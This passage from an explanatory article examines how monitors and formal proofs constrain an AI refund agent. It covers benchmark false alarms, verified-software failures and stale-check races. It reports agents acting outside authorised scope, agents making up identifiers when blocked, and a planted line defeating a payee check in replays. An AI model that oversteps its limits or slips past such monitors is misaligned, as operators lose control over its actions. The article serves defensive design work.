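| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

STAC has no harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate comes from AgentDojo alone. The rate was highest in banking, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

The main reason is that AgentDojo contains no approvals. Each of the five rules has the form

□( risky action → once(approval) )

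If no approval ever appears in the record, once(approval) is always false, and the rule becomes □¬(risky action), which bans the action entirely. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

Better record-keeping wouldn't fix this in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve anything later. STAC has longer conversations, but an approval comes before the harmful step in only three of its 483 attacks. Neither benchmark records timestamps or structured state changes, so neither can be used to test a rule about deadlines, and a running total like the one in C3 would be hard to check. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, where the customer explicitly agreed to a change before the agent made it in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how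 many a monitor would catch.

A rule that uses facts the benchmark does record works better. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about moving money with one that allows transfers only to known payees:

□( transfer(p) → once(known_payee(p)) )

The known-payee rule cut false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs to six, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks caught from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, it removed 75 false alarms. The rule is only as reliable as the record of known payees, which an attacker may be able to influence.

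None of these figures measures lost work. A false alarm in a replay means a monitor would have interrupted the run, but the agent might then have asked for approval and carried on. If the refund agent's monitor can read the approval log, C2 blocks only refunds that lack approval. Otherwise, it blocks every refund above $500.

### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, and one of the nine claims they grade is that enforcement reduces safe success. The results of Sah and colleagues don't support this claim, since safe success was no lower with a verifier than without one. Dantas and colleagues explain the reduction by saying that agents make up identifiers when a monitor blocks the legitimate route. This may sometimes happen, but the "John Doe" agent had no verifier to block it. The review also cites a separate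 benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, but no monitor was blocking that agent either.

To grade the claims, Dantas and colleagues adapted GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels from "high" to "very low". No claim reached "high". Two reached "moderate":

- No agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, out of 16 tested.
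- Language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time (which doesn't mean that the formulas say what they should).

The other seven are graded "very low", which means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. They include the verifier tax and the 100% compliance of monitored agents in narrow settings. The grade suits the verifier tax better, because how often a model recovers from a block has to be measured and may be very different for another model. The 100% compliance follows largely from the design, as it did with Soteria.

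The review acknowledges its own weaknesses. One person selected the studies in a ten-day search and didn't keep the individual screening records. In September 2026, three of its authors repeated the search and screened 37 results. They mostly agreed with one another. They unanimously judged three of the 38 included studies to be outside the review's scope, and they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed. Fifteen of the 38 had not been peer reviewed. The grading is also generous, because every claim started at "high", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low".

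At least one figure in the review is also misleading. The 80.4% that the review gives as the household agent's task completion rate under ProbGuard is the completion rate with warnings divided by the rate without them.

### When blocking costs work and when it saves it

A monitor that blocks every violation changes the number of successful runs in three ways:

change in successes = failures rescued − unsafe successes lost − safe successes lost

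In the example with 100 refund requests, this is 6 − 10 − 0 = −4.

Blocking an action can turn a failed task into a successful one when the action would have spoiled the result and the agent can still do something else. C3 is an example, because a refund larger than the customer paid is always wrong. Blocking it can only help, as long as the agent then tries a smaller amount or calls a colleague.

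Enforcement turns an unsafe success into a failure when the rule is about procedure and the agent can't find a permitted way to finish. C1 carries this risk, but recovery should be easy because the agent only has to verify the customer and repeat the request. If C1 is a hard limit, the shop shouldn't count such a failure as a loss, although a genuine customer who would otherwise have received her $80 may disagree.

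Enforcement stops the agent from safely completing a task only when it raises a false alarm, which happens when a rule is badly written or facts are missing. C4 blocks the most safe work this way, because label tracking can also stop harmless emails. C2 causes delays, because even a correct refund above $500 has to wait for a human, as the shop chose when it wrote the rule.

The shop can estimate all three terms by running the same test requests with and without the monitor and sorting the results as in the table of 100 requests.

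## What can break a constraint that has been proved?

Developers have used formally verified software long enough to see that when it fails, the fault is usually outside the parts that the proofs cover.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three verified systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

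| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server applies an update twice when the network duplicates a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault lets incorrect programs pass |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. It found none, so the proofs had worked as intended. The faulty connecting parts were typically only a few hundred lines of code.

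One of the 11 bugs could easily affect the shop. A server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for those characters inside a command's arguments, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Suppose the monitor checks a refund as structured data and then pastes the order number into a line of text for the payment system. If the order number contains a line break and another refund, the payment system will also make that second refund, which the monitor never checked.

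For one of the specification bugs, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of a server so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The server's developers replied that they had known about this omission and didn't consider the handling of duplicates part of the property they were proving. The shop's designer can run the same kind of test by deleting the condition refunded(o) + a ≤ paid(o) from the code. If the proof of C3 still succeeds, it doesn't cover the refund limit she thinks it covers.

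All three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about commercial software. The locations of the bugs are more informative, because later cases follow the same pattern.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers proved that the key stays private and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed in 2017 that an attacker could nevertheless decrypt traffic:

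1. After the third message, the device sends the fourth and installs the key. It then numbers each packet that it encrypts. The encryption is secure only if no number repeats under the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts its numbering.
4. Different packets now have the same number, which lets the attacker decrypt them.

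Both proved statements remain true, because the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side. The proof didn't model when a device installs the key. Windows and iOS were safe from this version of the attack only because they ignored repeats of the third message, which violated the standard.

In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the attack. The model drops the usual assumption that encryption is perfect and lets the attacker exploit repeated numbers. It exhibits the attack when the countermeasures are left out. The researchers proved that the keys stay secret with certain countermeasures in place.

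### Verified software in 2026

The preprint *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with verified components. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another could make a counter overflow and repeat, much as in the Wi-Fi attack. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof.

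Bhargavan (2026), one of libcrux's developers, wrote in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. Kobeissi later expanded the preprint to cover 13 vulnerabilities. Errors in specifications seem plausible given Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*. Over nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications behind the proofs. Bugs were more common in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, though the verified source had 245,000 lines.

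The proof software can also be at fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes a test of a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a proof assistant. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. More than 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run.

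In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. Given a position far beyond the end, the version used in proofs returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean's core proof checker wasn't at fault, and listing the proof's assumptions would have shown that it relied on compiled code. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

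A designer can introduce a contradiction even when the software has no bugs. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives examples of contradictory specifications that most tools for one formal method would report as "100% proven". Suppose the shop's specification assumes that every order has a positive price, and a colleague adds free replacement orders with a price of zero. A verifier can then "prove" C3 for any code. Jaeger and Hardin recommend building an implementation, even a dummy one, because no program can satisfy a contradictory specification. For the refund agent, writing down one example state that meets every assumption would be enough.

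### When the facts change after the check

The facts can change between the monitor's check and the payment, as with the two simultaneous $400 refunds earlier. For example, a colleague might refund the same order by hand.

Outdated checks have caused serious failures in systems without AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains one such outage, in October 2025. Several automated workers applied plans to keep a database service's network addresses up to date. Each worker checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One worker ran so late that its check was out of date when it overwrote a newer plan with its old one. A second worker then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the service. Customers couldn't make new connections to the database for almost three hours, and other services had problems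 until the next afternoon.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compare ways of preventing such errors when an AI agent proposes the action. They used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting access, on the PostgreSQL database. After the agent read the data, they changed it, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the action unsafe. The rates of safe completion below are shares of all cases, including those in which the right response was to block the action.

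| Check | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only if no tracked data has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Write only if this record hasn't changed | 80% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Write only if the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |
| Check the conditions first, then write separately | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. In a busier simulation, checking for changes to the record needlessly blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless. The 45.5% in the last row is also artificial, because the researchers forced each change into the gap between check and write. When changes arrived at random times, checking first and writing separately caused unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, which is rare enough that ordinary testing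 could easily miss the error.

The third row suits C3. The check and the update become a single database statement, and no other change to the order can come between them:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 400
WHERE  id = 17 AND refunded + 400 <= paid
```

If a colleague has just refunded $400 on this $620 order, the statement changes nothing and the monitor doesn't issue the refund. If she has only added a note to the order, the refund goes ahead. As in the ToolGate example, the statement has to run before the payment request goes out.

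This check can catch only the dangers that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues tried five that the list left out, such as an expired approval, and the check let all of them through. The cruder check for changes to the record stopped three of the five, because those three happened to alter the record. The shop could reasonably use both checks for refunds above $500, where an unnecessary delay does little harm.

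Conditions that depend on another table or system are harder to enforce. In 100 trials, one program tried to delete a file on the condition that a separate table held no links to it, while another program was adding such a link. The database allowed the deletion every time, because it could check the condition against a slightly older copy of the data. The deletions stopped when both programs had to lock the file's record before checking anything. C2 has this problem if approvals are stored in a separate system. In the tests, when an outside service checked permission before the write, 9.1% of decisions led to an unsafe write because somebody withdrew permission between the check and the write.

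The record of what the agent read must come from the software, not the model. When the check used the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some of the small models in the test often wrote the wrong number. Checks that rely on past events in a trace need the same care. In a replay by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line could defeat a simple check on where a payee came from. It did so in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each payee to the lookup that produced it prevented this.

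### When several agents each obey the rules

Suppose the shop has one agent for chat and another for email, each with its own monitor and running total. A customer who paid $620 asks each agent for $400.

| Step | Chat agent's total | Email agent's total | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors check C3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both agents refund $400 | $400 | $400 | $800 |

C3 holds in each agent's trace but is violated in the combined trace. A refinement proof could still succeed for each monitor separately, since each correctly implements the specification for the refunds it tracks.

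Some rules still hold when two agents' traces are interleaved. C1 does because it has the form "only after". If an identity check comes before a refund in one agent's trace, it still comes before that refund in the merged trace, because merging adds events but never removes or reorders them. C2, as specified, holds for the same reason. Rules that count or add fail, including C3 and any rule that each approval covers only one refund. The rule that nobody may approve a refund she asked for also fails, because an employee could make the request through one agent and approve it through the other.

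The straightforward repair is a single total for each order, which both monitors update with the database statement above. If they can't share a total, the shop can give each monitor a fixed allowance L so that

L_chat(o) + L_email(o) ≤ paid(o)

If each agent has a $310 allowance, the two together can never refund more than $620 on the order. But neither can give a full refund without first getting some of the other's allowance, which requires the coordination the allowances were meant to avoid.

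### Tools whose arguments don't reveal their effects

A browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands) has no short contract, because its effects depend on the website it visits or the script it runs. A monitor could read each script before it runs, but no program can decide for every possible script whether it would ever send a refund request. The monitor must therefore sometimes miss a dangerous script or block a harmless one.

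One response is to replace such tools with narrower ones. If the agent uses the shell only to produce a weekly sales report, the shop can give it a tool called weekly_report, which takes only a date. This tool's contract is short enough to check, but the agent can no longer handle requests that nobody anticipated.

The shop can keep more of that flexibility by isolating the shell on a separate virtual computer that has no payment credentials and can reach the network only through the monitor. The tool's contract then becomes "may change anything inside this computer and nothing outside it". C3 still holds whatever the script does, because the script can issue a refund only through a call that the monitor checks. The proof now relies on the isolation software having no security holes. C4 needs a further restriction, because a script that can read card numbers could hide one in any message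 it is allowed to send, including the address of a web page it asks to load. The safest choice is to keep card numbers off that computer.

The shop also has to look for routes that bypass the monitor. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their own agents acted outside their authorised scope. The shop should therefore list every credential that can move money and confirm that the payment system rejects requests sent directly from the agent's computer.

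### How far can proofs reach?

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

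The best argument for proof is that testing can't cover every situation a powerful system might meet or create, so high-stakes uses need a guarantee that covers untested cases. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) add in *Provably Safe Systems* that even a superhuman AI can't do what is mathematically impossible. A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and rely only on a small, simple checker. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a warning about that checker, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the trick relied on an optional shortcut and left a visible trace.

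Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the world. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm people, researchers would need a far better model of the human body than any biologists have, along with measurements that nobody can take. He doubts that AI will improve such models enough before dangerous systems arrive. Dickson also argues that guarantees about physical systems are harder to pass on than mathematical proofs, which anyone can check on a laptop, because someone must repeatedly inspect a particular machine to confirm that it still matches its description.

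Supporters reasonably reply that a proof doesn't need a complete model of the world. The model can represent uncertainty, for example by giving a range for each unknown quantity, and it can allow more behaviour than is really possible, as the refund specification does. Supporters can also choose a narrower property to prove. Proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list requires a model of its software and hardware, but not of the human body. People still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, though, and that requires judging how each one could affect the body.

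A short calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε in every world its model allows, and the probability that the real world is not among them is δ. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

Better proofs reduce ε, but only observation and experiment can reduce δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the total is still about 1%, and an estimate of δ that low seems hard to defend for a model of society. Dickson seems right about effects on bodies and societies, at least for now. His objection is much weaker for a software interface, where engineers wrote both sides and can often change the system until it fits the model.

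The refund agent involves claims of both kinds:

| Claim | What it concerns | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never allows refunds above what the customer paid | The shop's software | A proof |
| The payment provider pays each request only once | Another company's software | A proof by the provider, or a contract and tests |
| The person who passed the identity check is the customer | The wider world | Fraud statistics |
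| The refunds treat customers fairly | The wider world | Human judgement, since nobody has a formal definition |

Jaeger and Hardin advise designers to document what they have left out of a system's specification, because formalising a complete system is generally not feasible. For the shop, that document would include the last three rows of this table.
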